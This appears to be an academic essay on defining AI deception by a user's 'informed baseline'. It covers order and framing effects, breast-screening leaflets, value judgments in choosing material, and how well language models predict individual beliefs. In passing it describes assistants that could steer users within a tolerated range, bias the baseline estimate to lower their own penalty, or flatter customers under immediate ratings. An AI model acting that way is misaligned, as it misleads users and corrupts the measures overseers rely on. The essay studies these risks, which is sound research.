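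The informed baseline is a practical tool, so small differences among the sets of beliefs a fully informed user might hold would do little harm. The differences become a problem when they are so large that a statement moves the user toward one set of beliefs and away from another.

### Different starting points

In the supplement example, the two trials together count 2 to 1 against the supplement, so a user who starts with a credence of 0.5 ends at 1/3. For a user who starts at 0.9, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which is a credence of 0.82. Both users have seen the same evidence and given it the same weight, yet one thinks the supplement probably doesn't help and the other is fairly sure that it does.

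This makes the baseline differ from user to user, but each user still has exactly one informed belief. Norlin draws a similar distinction for theories of a person's good. He warns against assuming that fully informed people would all see things the same way, since what is good under full information could still vary from person to person. A developer can account for these differences by calculating a separate baseline for each user.

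However, a personal baseline also preserves the user's prejudices. Suppose the second user got her credence of 0.9 from advertisements. If the assistant says nothing, the penalty is 0.03. If it persuades her to disregard the advertisements and judge the trials starting from a credence of 0.5, she ends at 1/3 and the penalty is 0.50. Full information should include any evidence that such advertisements are unreliable, so a user who would respond to that evidence has a lower baseline. But if she would still trust the advertisements after reading it, the penalty discourages the assistant from persuading her by other means to distrust them.

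The developer could give every user the same starting credence of 0.5, but this would discard users' evidence as well as their prejudices. A user who took the supplement for a year and felt better has some reason to start higher. A starting credence of 0.5 is also not neutral. If only one in ten supplements of this kind works, 0.1 is more sensible, and the two trials would lower it to 0.05.

Even a user's own starting credence is hard to determine. Suppose she already knew about the favorable trial when she reported her 0.9. The developer should then count only the unfavorable trial, which gives a baseline of 0.53. Counting both would count the favorable trial twice and give a baseline of 0.82. The developer also has to record her credence before the assistant has influenced it. Otherwise, if the assistant persuaded a user to move from 0.5 to 0.9 last week without any evidence, this week's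 baseline would be 0.82 instead of 1/3.

Starting points matter less when the evidence is strong. If the evidence were 1,000 to 1 against the supplement, the users who began at 0.5 and 0.9 would end at 0.001 and 0.009, and the difference would be unlikely to affect any practical decision.

### The order of the evidence

These calculations assume that the user gives each trial its proper weight. Suppose instead that she gives the second trial she hears about only half weight, which means multiplying her odds by the square root of its strength. She starts at a probability of 0.5. If she hears about the favorable trial first, her odds rise to 4 to 1. The unfavorable trial then divides them by only 2.83 instead of 8, which leaves her at 0.59. If she hears about the unfavorable trial first, her odds fall to 1 to 8, and the favorable trial only doubles them, which leaves her at 0.20.

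Here the baseline is indeterminate, because the same person, with the same starting credence and the same evidence, could arrive at either of two informed beliefs. Which one is used as the baseline can reverse the assistant's incentives. Suppose the assistant says that the evidence is mixed but leans against the supplement, and her credence falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

| What the assistant says | Her credence | Penalty if the baseline is 0.59 | Penalty if the baseline is 0.20 |
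|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.193 |
| The evidence leans against it | 0.40 | 0.070 | 0.092 |

Under Tarsney's definition, the assistant's accurate statement would be deceptive with the higher baseline, because it moves her away from her informed belief. With the lower baseline, the same statement moves her closer to that belief and isn't deceptive.

The half weight is only an illustration, but psychologists have found order effects in many experiments. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn reviewed this work in 1992 and concluded that whether earlier or later items get more weight depends partly on when people are asked for their belief. With a short series of simple items, people tend to give more weight to later items if they state their belief after each one, and to earlier items if they state it only at the end. If the user in the example gave half weight to the first trial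 instead of the second, the two results would swap. A developer could therefore get a different baseline by changing only the timing of the questions.

### Words, pictures and numbers

The medium in which a person represents the facts can matter as well as the order. Brandt's test of a desire requires her to bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can affect her desires differently depending on whether she represents them in words, pictures or numbers, and that nothing about the facts makes one medium the correct one. If so, the facts alone may not determine what she would want after facing them.

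Asking for the most vivid medium doesn't solve the problem. Consider a treatment that causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000. A film of a patient having the reaction shows how bad it is but not how rare, and the figure alone conveys little of the suffering. Vividness may also change how strongly a person's existing desires affect her. Miyazono describes the philosopher Neil Sinhababu's view that representing something vividly increases the effects of desires about it, which is why seeing Facebook on a screen can keep someone there longer than they intended. On this view, the film could strengthen a patient's wish to avoid the reaction without teaching her anything new.

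Wording can have a similar effect even when the information is all numbers. In an experiment published in 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many patients in 100 would be alive at each stage (90 just after surgery, for example), and others read how many would have died (10 just after surgery). Radiation caused no immediate deaths, but 22 in 100 patients were alive after five years, compared with 34 for surgery. Radiation was chosen by 18% of participants who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients, so expert knowledge doesn't seem to protect people from it.

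A researcher can check which presentation gives people more accurate factual beliefs. The patient's chance of surviving five years after surgery is 34 in 100 in both versions, so anyone who comes away with a different figure has misunderstood. The researcher can't check her belief that surgery is the better choice for her in the same way. The survival figures may make people worry too little about dying in the operation, or the death figures may make them worry too much. Showing her both versions would give her a fuller picture, but she would still have to read one first, and the order might affect what she concludes.

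### Choosing among informed selves

A developer also has to decide what the person does with the information. The woman in the earlier example is deciding whether it would be wrong to move her father into a care home. One informed version of her reads about care homes for a month and thinks the question over alone. Another spends a year discussing it with her relatives, and a third visits the home every day. All three have plenty of information and time to think, but their credences that the move would be wrong might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

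To call one of these versions the right one, we need a reason to prefer her way of reflecting. David Enoch, in an argument that Sobel discusses, compares the problem to charging a watch. Charging it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show the correct time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge it. Enoch thinks correcting a person's desires is equally pointless if those desires determine what is good for her.

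On factual questions, developers can avoid Enoch's objection because a right answer exists. They could take several hundred questions that researchers have settled, have groups of people use different procedures to study the evidence available before each was settled, and choose the procedure that produced the most accurate credences. This would give them a reason to prefer one order or format over another. For new questions, the baseline would still be what people conclude from the evidence, because developers would use the known answers only to choose the procedure.

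Developers have no settled answers to test against on questions of value, unless they accept someone's view of which values are correct. A procedure that works well for medical facts might not suit the care-home question. Reading summaries alone may help people estimate a risk, but it isn't obvious that it would help a daughter work out what she owes her father.

The developer could let the woman choose the procedure herself, but she may never have thought about how to reflect on such a question, or may have conflicting views about it. She could also choose badly. If she doesn't want to hear anything against her opinion, she might prefer a procedure that ends before she has to, and the resulting baseline would hardly be informed.

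Asking which procedure the woman would choose if she were better informed is circular, because we would first need to know which better-informed version of her to ask. Each version might also approve of the procedure that produced her. If she spent a year discussing the question only with her brother and came to share his opinion, she would probably think he had been the right person to talk to. If she had spent that year talking with her sister instead, she might have been just as satisfied with the opposite opinion.

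So which version to listen to may be partly her own decision. Knowing what each version would think could help her decide, but it wouldn't settle the choice. If she hasn't made that decision, the developer has no single informed belief to estimate, however good the data. An assistant trained to move her toward 0.3 or 0.8 would be making part of the decision for her.

This doesn't make every answer equally good. All three versions of the woman might agree that moving her father without telling him would be wrong, even if they disagreed about whether he should move. Agreement among people who reflect in very different ways is some evidence that their conclusion doesn't depend on the method of reflection.

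### A standard procedure, an average or a range

The developer could choose one procedure for everyone, average the results of several, or penalize only beliefs outside the range that reasonable procedures produce. The table shows how each rule would score an assistant if the user starts at 0.5 and gives half weight to whichever trial she hears about second, but gives both full weight if she sees them side by side. It assumes that the developer has chosen the side-by-side format as the standard procedure. For the range rule, the penalty is the divergence from the nearer end of the range.

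| What the assistant tells her | Her credence | Standard procedure (baseline 0.33) | Average of the two orders (baseline 0.39) | Range (0.20 to 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Only the favorable trial | 0.80 | 0.511 | 0.395 | 0.119 |
| Only the unfavorable trial | 0.11 | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.033 |
| Both, favorable first | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Both, unfavorable first | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0 |
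| Both, side by side | 0.33 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

Sobel's ice-cream test is a model for the standard procedure. The testers can rule out the effect of toothpaste without knowing which flavor someone prefers, and a developer can likewise see that a user's belief about a supplement shouldn't depend on which trial she read about first. The side-by-side format gives sensible scores in the table and would encourage the assistant to present the trials side by side too.

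These scores depend on choosing an unbiased format. If the developer had made reading the favorable trial first the standard procedure, the baseline would be 0.59, and the effect of an arbitrary reading order would be built into the standard for everyone. An assistant that described both trials side by side would then get a penalty of 0.133, nine times the penalty for silence.

Fumagalli considers a related objection to theories of welfare, which is that different methods of reconstructing informed preferences yield different preferences. He replies that the information required can reasonably vary from case to case. This supports using a short leaflet for a question about headache pills and a longer procedure for one about surgery, but it doesn't resolve cases where two equally thorough procedures give different answers to the same question.

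Averaging across procedures avoids having to pick one, but it gives odd results in the example. Silence gets a lower penalty than telling the user about both trials one after the other, in either order. The average is also 0.39, whereas a user who weighed both trials properly would reach 1/3. The user in the example underweights whichever trial she hears second, and averaging the two orders doesn't correct this.

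The average also depends on which versions of the procedure are included. It rises to 0.49 with three versions that put the favorable trial first and one that puts the unfavorable trial first. Crazy88 and a co-author discuss the same difficulty for a person's informed selves at different times. They note that favoring one of these selves seems arbitrary, while combining them requires a way to trade off their conflicting preferences. Credences are easier to combine than preferences because they share a scale from 0 to 1, but someone still has to choose the weights. Crazy88 and the co-author propose a parliament of simulated selves, which has a similar weakness. They acknowledge that choosing its members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane.

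The range rule accepts that several answers may be reasonable. This fits Shemmer's example of a person whose fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The informed self would like the actual person to convert too, but converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Shemmer concludes that what is unreasonable for the actual person limits what the informed self can justifiably want for her. The example concerns wants, but it suggests a similar limit on the penalty. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, an assistant shouldn't be penalized merely because the user's informed self would convert.

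The drawback is that any credence from 0.20 to 0.59 then carries no penalty. Suppose the supplement is worth its price to the user only if her credence that it helps is above 0.4. The assistant could lead her to buy it or not by choosing which trial to describe first, and the penalty would be 0 either way. An assistant with some other incentive to make the sale could take advantage of this.

The rule also weakens the penalty for beliefs outside the range. The penalty for hiding the unfavorable trial is 0.119, compared with 0.511 under the standard procedure. If the assistant mentions both trials but plays down the unfavorable one so that her belief ends at 2/3, the penalty falls from 0.231 to 0.014. Adding procedures can widen the range but never narrow it, so a single badly designed one could leave a misleading statement unpenalized.

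The range of informed beliefs is much narrower when all the evidence points the same way. Suppose a user is 0.9 sure that two medicines are safe together, and two independent sources provide evidence against this with likelihood ratios of 30 to 1 and 100 to 1. If she gives half weight to whichever she reads second, she ends at 0.03 or 0.02, depending on the order. A false reassurance that raised her credence to 0.95 would incur a penalty of 2.78, measured from the nearer end of the range. By contrast, the possible informed credences of the woman deciding about her father range from 0.3 to 0.8, so the rule would permit an assistant to leave her fairly sure either that the move was right or that it was wrong.

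## Value judgments in choosing the information and the conditions

To measure what a user would believe if fully informed, someone must first choose what she reads. Tarsney wanted to keep contested judgments out of this step. He designed semi-ideal conditions that researchers could create, or come close to creating, so that they could find out what people conclude instead of arguing about what they ought to conclude.

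### Why Tarsney leaves the verdict to the user

Tarsney argues against objective standards because they invite paternalism, such as hiding a vaccine's side effects to protect a justified belief in its safety. Similarly, when the goal is to improve choices, an assistant tasked with getting people to do what is good for them might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to someone who thinks too little about her future health. Tarsney adds that paternalism is generally unnecessary where judgments about what is justified or good are uncontroversial. He takes no position on paternalism in general, but he thinks we should not approve of it from AI systems for the foreseeable future.

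Suppose the evidence justifies a credence of 0.98 that a vaccine is safe, and a user starts at 0.95. If the assistant mentions a rare side effect, she overreacts and her credence falls to 0.70. If she read everything and thought it over, she would settle on 0.80.

| Baseline | Penalty for hiding the side effect | Penalty for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief the evidence justifies (0.98) | 0.012 | 0.276 |
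| What she would conclude herself (0.80) | 0.140 | 0.026 |

The penalty is again the divergence D(q ‖ p), where q is the baseline. The objective standard penalizes the assistant less if it hides the side effect, while Tarsney's penalizes it less if it mentions the side effect.

His standard gives less protection to a user whose first reaction is stronger than her considered one. If she would settle on 0.96 after reading everything, the penalty is 0.001 for hiding the side effect and 0.223 for mentioning it without explanation. A full explanation that brought her to 0.96 would have no penalty, but this improves on hiding the side effect by only 0.001. The standard discourages hiding evidence only when that evidence would lastingly change her belief.

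### Five decisions and one screening test

Tarsney leaves the conclusion to the user, but someone else still has to decide:

- which information is relevant to the question
- which sources to include
- how long she needs to think
- which of her beliefs the penalty will score
- whether an error in one direction counts for more than an error in the other

Most people would make these decisions in much the same way for the two medicines, but breast screening is harder. England's National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a breast X-ray every three years from their early fifties until they turn 71. According to NHS England's *NHS breast screening* (2024), a leaflet for women deciding whether to go, screening saves about one life for every 200 women screened. About three in every 200 are diagnosed with a cancer that would never have threatened their lives, which doctors call overdiagnosis.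 Doctors can't always tell which cancers these are, so they offer treatment to everyone diagnosed. The leaflet described both figures as debated and as the best estimates of a group of experts.

NHS England revised its leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening* in April 2025 after a review with input from clinical, patient and charity groups. The new version still names overdiagnosis as the main risk but gives no figure for it or for lives saved. It does report that of every 100 women screened, 96 need no further tests and four do, one of whom has cancer. A woman with only this version can't compare one life saved with three overdiagnoses. She can work out that three women in 100 have a false alarm at each screening, but even that figure depends on the period someone chooses. Over seven screenings, about 19 women in 100 would have at least one false alarm if the risk were the same each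 time and independent of earlier results.

In *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues tested how much the choice of facts matters by randomly assigning 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 to one of two leaflets. Both covered false alarms and the deaths screening prevents, but only one covered overdiagnosis. About three weeks later, 74% of the women with the fuller leaflet intended to be screened, compared with 87% of the others.

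The trial didn't measure credences, but its two leaflets can illustrate the effect on a penalty. Suppose a woman's credence that screening is right for her is 0.80, and that she would settle on 0.85 after studying the shorter leaflet and 0.55 after studying the fuller one. If an assistant tells her about overdiagnosis, her credence falls to 0.60.

| Information behind the baseline | Her informed credence | Penalty for leaving out overdiagnosis | Penalty for mentioning it |
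|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented and false alarms | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.149 |
| The same, plus overdiagnosis | 0.55 | 0.159 | 0.005 |

Whoever leaves overdiagnosis out of the material also trains the assistant not to mention it.

Personal stories could push the baseline the other way. On the 2024 figures, screening overdiagnoses three women for every one whose life it saves, and an overdiagnosed woman usually can't find out that she was. She may believe that screening saved her life, so a researcher who collected patients' stories would probably hear about many more lives saved than there were. Without the stories, however, the user would learn how often women have unnecessary treatment but not what a mastectomy is like.

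Other trials found smaller effects than Hersch and colleagues did. In *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, an Italian trial, 84% of women who received fuller information online attended screening, compared with 83% of those who received a standard brochure. But only 38% of the first group knew about overdiagnosis afterwards, so the trial can't show what women would do once they understood it. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* reports that Spanish women who read about the harms had similar intentions about screening to women whose leaflet omitted the harms.

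*Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with nearly 16,000 French women. Of those who received a detailed leaflet, 40.25% attended screening, compared with 42.13% of those who received the usual letter and leaflet. In a subgroup analysis, the detailed leaflet reduced attendance among women with lower estimated household incomes. The researchers suggest that people with less education may react more strongly to information about harms, or may have found the leaflet hard to understand. A considered decision deserves more respect than one based on a misunderstanding, but Tarsney's conditions treat the two alike because they require only that someone has presented the information.

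A stricter definition could require the woman to understand what she read, but then someone would have to decide how much understanding is enough. Hersch and colleagues counted a choice as informed if the woman had adequate knowledge and her intentions matched her attitudes. Of the women given the fuller leaflet, 24% met this standard when the knowledge test included numbers, and 50% did when it covered only the concepts.

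How long to wait after informing people is also a choice. *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening* followed the same Australian women for two years. Those who had read about overdiagnosis still knew more, but were about as likely to have been screened (55.1%, compared with 56.0% of the others). An informed answer based on their intentions after three weeks would therefore differ from one based on what they did over two years. Neither is clearly right, because the women may have changed their minds on reflection or gone along with a doctor's advice despite their doubts.

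A developer could avoid judging whether screening is right for the user by scoring only her factual beliefs, but the choice of facts would still matter. If the penalty covered her belief about lives saved but not her belief about overdiagnosis, an assistant that told her only about the lives saved would have a penalty of 0. The developer also has to choose which topics the penalty covers. Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions such as Tarsney's, which don't refer to a system's beliefs or aims, include comparatively simple and less dangerous forms of deception. Scoring only high-stakes questions would exclude some of these, but someone would have to decide which questions are high-stakes.

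The penalty's formula also reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even when it weights them equally. If the user's informed credence that screening is right for her is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, then with equal weights the best credence to leave her with is the average, 0.70. A health service that worried more about missed cancers might triple the penalty for leaving women below their informed credence, which would raise the best credence to 0.80. One that worried more about unnecessary treatment might triple the penalty for leaving them above it, which would lower the best credence to 0.60.

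### "Relevant" and "adequate"

On a factual question, relevance doesn't depend on anyone's values. A document is relevant if it changes how probable the answer is. When the question is whether screening is right for someone, relevance depends partly on what ought to matter to her. The amount the NHS spends on screening is relevant if she should consider other patients' needs, but not if she should think only of her own health.

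Letting each woman choose what to read would respect her own view of what matters, but Hersch and colleagues note that most women don't know that screening can detect harmless disease, so few would think to ask about it. Including everything that anyone considers relevant would avoid taking sides, but nobody would have time to read it all, so someone would have to shorten it.

People who disagree about an answer often disagree about how hard the question is, and so about how much time is adequate. Someone who thinks eating meat is obviously wrong might consider ten minutes plenty, while someone who feels torn might want months.

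Tarsney proposes "defensive" AI systems that would add context to other systems' misleading statements. If the law required people to use them, he would want strong assurances that their training was politically neutral, and he suggests collecting the human feedback for that training from a random sample of the population. A random sample of people could also choose the material for an informed baseline. This would prevent the developer from making the choice alone, but the majority's idea of relevance could still determine what a member of a minority reads.

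Tarsney's conditions avoid the value judgment that concerned him most, because nobody has to say which conclusion is correct. On contested questions, though, deciding what counts as "relevant" and "adequate" still requires other value judgments.

### Enoch's question: why idealize?

Even if everyone agreed on the material and the time, someone could ask why the informed answer should count for more than the answer the user gives now. David Enoch put this question to theories of a person's good in "Why Idealize?" (2005). His argument, as Sobel presents it, runs roughly as follows:

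1. A theory that bases a person's good on her idealized desires, instead of her actual ones, needs a reason for idealizing them.
2. The natural reason for improving any procedure is that it will then track an independent truth more reliably, as a watch does with a charged battery.
3. If a person's desires create what is good for her, there is no independent truth about her good for them to track.
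4. So a theory of this kind can't give the natural reason.
5. No other reason is good enough.
6. So the theory has no good reason to idealize.

Enoch defends the fifth premise against two suggestions. The first is that idealizing gives the right verdicts. He replies that philosophers could construct many theories that do so, and that a theory therefore needs something more in its favor. The second is that idealizing matches ordinary practice, because people trust their desires more when they know more about the options. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume that some things are good whatever anyone wants, which is the natural reason again. He makes an exception for theories openly meant to revise the everyday idea of value.

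Sobel replies that the natural reason for idealizing can apply to a different truth, as his ice-cream test illustrates. Even if no independent fact makes one option better for a person, there are facts about what each option would be like for her, and idealizing gives her an accurate impression of them. Sobel also doubts that philosophers adopted the full-information standard to get the verdicts they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

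Enoch also argues that theories of this kind should favor actual desires by default, because the theories aim to connect a person's good to who she actually is. Sobel answers that people happily ask locals which restaurants are good and don't find the resulting desires alien. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that such theories do require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most of their supporters think.

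The natural reason to use an informed baseline is that more information can help users find the right answer. This reason applies to factual questions, which have right answers, but it may not apply to beliefs about value. If there are independent moral truths, more information might help the user form beliefs that match them, but a developer has no agreed way to check whether it does. If there are no such truths, the developer needs a different reason, like Sobel's.

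Sobel's reason does offer a test of relevance, which is whether the information gives the user a more accurate impression of her options. By this test, the screening material should include the rate of overdiagnosis and some account of what treatment is like. But the test doesn't determine how long she should think or how she should weigh a false alarm against a life saved. It also leaves room for disagreement about how much information she needs. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required only that she be able to imagine her options accurately.

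### Whether the informed verdict has authority

Rosati argued that a person may have no reason to accept what her informed self thinks. Norlin illustrates the argument with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To fully understand how this makes them feel, her informed self would need empathy. If the actual person has none, she may not care what this more empathetic self wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted.

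The objection is weak when the belief is factual. Suppose the blunt friend thinks her remarks don't hurt anyone, and her informed self knows that they do. She is wrong whether or not she cares about the hurt. But suppose her credence that honesty is worth the hurt is 0.8, and a more empathetic version of her would put it at 0.2. An assistant that persuaded her to lower it to 0.2 would reduce its penalty by leading her to a view that depends on feelings she doesn't have.

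Rosati's objection is weaker when the informed self is closer to the actual person. Spending an hour with a screening leaflet would not change a woman's character or loyalties, and she can read the leaflet to check what her informed self would think. A person may also want to become more understanding. Beaulieu, who counts such ideals among a person's present motives, could say that the informed self's view then has some authority for that person even before she shares it.

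### People who prefer not to know

Some people would rather not have the information. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study what a well-meaning adviser should tell someone whose well-being depends on her beliefs as well as her actions. They distinguish disliking information for its own sake from disliking it even after taking its usefulness into account. In their example, a speaker about to give a seminar would rather not hear about typos in his slides if he can't fix them, because knowing would distract him, but he would want to know if he had a computer with him.

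In one of their simplest cases, a person wants to guess the answer to a yes-or-no question but finds some comfort in uncertainty. If her credence is p, her well-being is

k × p(1 − p) − (expected squared error of her guess)

where k measures the comfort. Her best guess is p itself, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), so her well-being is (k − 1) × p(1 − p). If the adviser tells her the answer, p becomes 0 or 1 and her well-being is 0. Suppose she starts at 0.5. If k is 0.5, her well-being without the answer is −0.125, so the adviser should tell her even though she dislikes knowing. If k is 1.5, it is 0.125, and the adviser should say nothing.

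Lipnowski and Mathevet show that when someone dislikes information for its own sake but may need some of it to act well, the adviser need only recommend an action. A doctor can tell a patient which treatment to have without explaining what a test revealed about her illness. Similarly, if a woman dreads thinking about cancer, an assistant could tell her whether to go for screening without giving her the figures. It would then have to decide for her how to weigh the lives saved against the overdiagnoses, so it would need to know her values, as Lipnowski and Mathevet assume the adviser does.

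Some patients want to hear only good news, but a doctor can't satisfy them by staying silent when the news is bad, because they will work out what the silence means. In the model, the doctor's best policy is to advise only healthy patients to go without treatment, but sometimes to recommend a drastic step, such as never smoking again, to healthy patients too. This makes the recommendation less alarming, because it doesn't prove that the patient is ill. The policy works because the patient knows about it and allows for it. A patient who didn't know about it would have a false belief about her health.

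An informed baseline would penalize an assistant for respecting a user's wish not to know something. Suppose a user's medical record shows that she has almost certainly inherited an untreatable disease. Her credence that she has inherited it is 0.5, and she has asked not to hear the result. If her baseline is 0.99, the penalty for silence is 0.637, and the assistant could reduce it to 0 by telling her. Penalizing only movement away from the baseline would avoid this, because silence would not change her credence. Defining the baseline by what her informed self would want her to believe could also respect her wish, but it would again allow useful falsehoods, which the narrower definition excludes. Letting users exempt a question from scoring would be simpler, as long as the assistant didn't steer them toward doing so.

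### Every baseline involves value judgments

A defender of the informed baseline can reply that the alternatives involve value judgments too. Under a baseline of doing nothing, a woman who never asks an assistant about screening still hears from the health service. Understanding Uncertainty's *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet* notes that an earlier, balanced NHS leaflet arrived with a letter making an appointment, which "might be considered a very strong 'nudge'". In the Spanish trial, the standard leaflet recommended screening without mentioning any harms, and only 0.5% of the women who received it made an informed choice. Measuring an assistant's influence from what those women believed would treat the health service's persuasion as neutral, so correcting it would count as interference.

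Involving value judgments is not enough reason to reject the informed baseline, since a baseline of doing nothing involves them too. But the two differ in who makes the judgments and how easily other people can see them. With a baseline of doing nothing, the developer takes the user's surroundings as they are, including whatever the health service and advertisers have put there. With an informed baseline, the developer or its panel chooses the material for every question, and a small omission can change what the assistant tells millions of people. Users would have little chance of noticing unless the developer published the material and the reasons for selecting it.

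If reasonable people would select different material, the developer could penalize only statements that move the user away from her informed belief under every selection. In the screening example, mentioning overdiagnosis moves her toward the baseline from the fuller leaflet but away from the baseline from the shorter one, so the developer would not penalize it. If the assistant told her that screening had no risks and her credence rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the developer would penalize the statement because she would be further from both baselines, with a divergence of 0.070 from the nearer one and 0.688 from the other.

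## Assistants that estimate the baseline badly or to their own advantage

After a developer has chosen the reading material, someone still has to find out what each user would conclude from it. Asking people directly takes thousands of hours for even one model, so in everyday use the assistant or another model would have to predict the answer. That prediction could be wrong by accident, or it could be biased in whichever direction lowers the assistant's penalty.

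### An early attempt to predict considered judgments

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions asked which of two quantities was larger, and others asked whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true. People could search the web when judging the political claims. They gave a probability for each claim within 30 seconds, then could revise it over the next 90 seconds and again over a further six minutes. The corresponding limits for the quantity questions were 15 seconds, one minute and three minutes. The researchers held back some final judgments and had algorithms predict them.

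| Prediction for political claims | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Everyone becomes certain of the truth | 0.242 |
| Everyone answers 50% | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.123 |
| Everyone gives the average answer for true claims, or for false ones | 0.112 |

A squared error of 0.123 means the predictions were typically off by about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm that achieved it pooled everyone's judgments on a claim and ignored who the user was. Predicting that everyone reaches the truth did far worse than predicting 50% every time, because many people were still unsure or mistaken when their time ran out. The prediction in the last row also used the truth, but combined it with how confident people usually become. So an assistant that knows the answer to a question still doesn't know what its user would conclude.

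The study is mainly of historical interest. Evans and colleagues called their dataset problematic because the slow judgments differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped, and because they couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise. Their algorithms also made almost no use of the content of the claims, which a current language model can read.

### What language models get wrong about individuals

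Researchers now give language models detailed information about a person and ask them to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such "digital twins" on 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share an article. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, but the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers to a given question averaged only 0.20.

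Accuracy scores look high because a model can do well by knowing what people in general say. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with a simple rule that predicts the average human answer for everyone. The rule predicted answers better in all four datasets. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from noise. Most of the lasting differences were specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning on human answers made the models recover less. The models recovered roughly a quarter on questions about support for policies and almost nothing on most others.

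The most favorable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which used long interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on a standard social survey, and 0.86 with survey answers added, compared with 0.74 for agents given only demographic facts. These scores are relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues note that the correlation reported for these agents is calculated across questions for each person, so it doesn't show how well the agents distinguish between people.

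All of these studies test predictions of what people say now, but the informed baseline depends on what they would say after reading and thinking. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It surveyed 391 people in Britain about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after each person read three Reddit comments on the topic. Six language models then predicted each person's final position from the starting position, some personal details and the same comments.

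The average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale. The models predicted more frequent but smaller changes of mind than people had, and they mostly predicted too many neutral positions. Their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to people's own rankings. When they also had to guess the starting positions, all six models made systematic errors in predicting the final ones. Guessing starting positions is itself hard. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that no model's guesses had a correlation above 0.31 with people's real starting positions.

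*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. For each of six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, the researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. Support for finishing the reactors ended between 31% and 49%, so every model produced a majority for halting construction, even though all six had knowledge of the real poll's result.

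The simulated citizens had only five personal details each, and their debates were much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators. A more detailed simulation might do better, but a developer who used these models to estimate informed opinion on the reactors would have been wrong about which side the majority took.

Errors in estimating the baseline matter little when nearly everyone who reads the evidence would agree, for example, that two medicines are dangerous together. They matter more when informed people disagree, because if the estimate drifts toward the average view or toward neutrality, the assistant is penalized for leaving a user with a considered view that is unusual.

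Another common error is to assume that users reason better than they do, which defeats the purpose of an informed baseline. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to make fewer reasoning errors than their humans. In the vaccine example, the evidence justifies a credence of 0.98 that the vaccine is safe, but the user would settle on 0.80 after reading everything. An estimator that assumes she reasons perfectly would set the baseline at 0.98, and the assistant would again get a lower penalty for hiding the side effect than for disclosing it. The developer would have unintentionally brought back the objective standard that Tarsney rejects.

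### Judging advice by its consequences

A developer could avoid predicting opinions by showing a judge the consequences of the assistant's advice. In *RLHS*, a simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television the customer chose can do what they needed. The judge rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome.

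The researchers tested the trained models with 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. True utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
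| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

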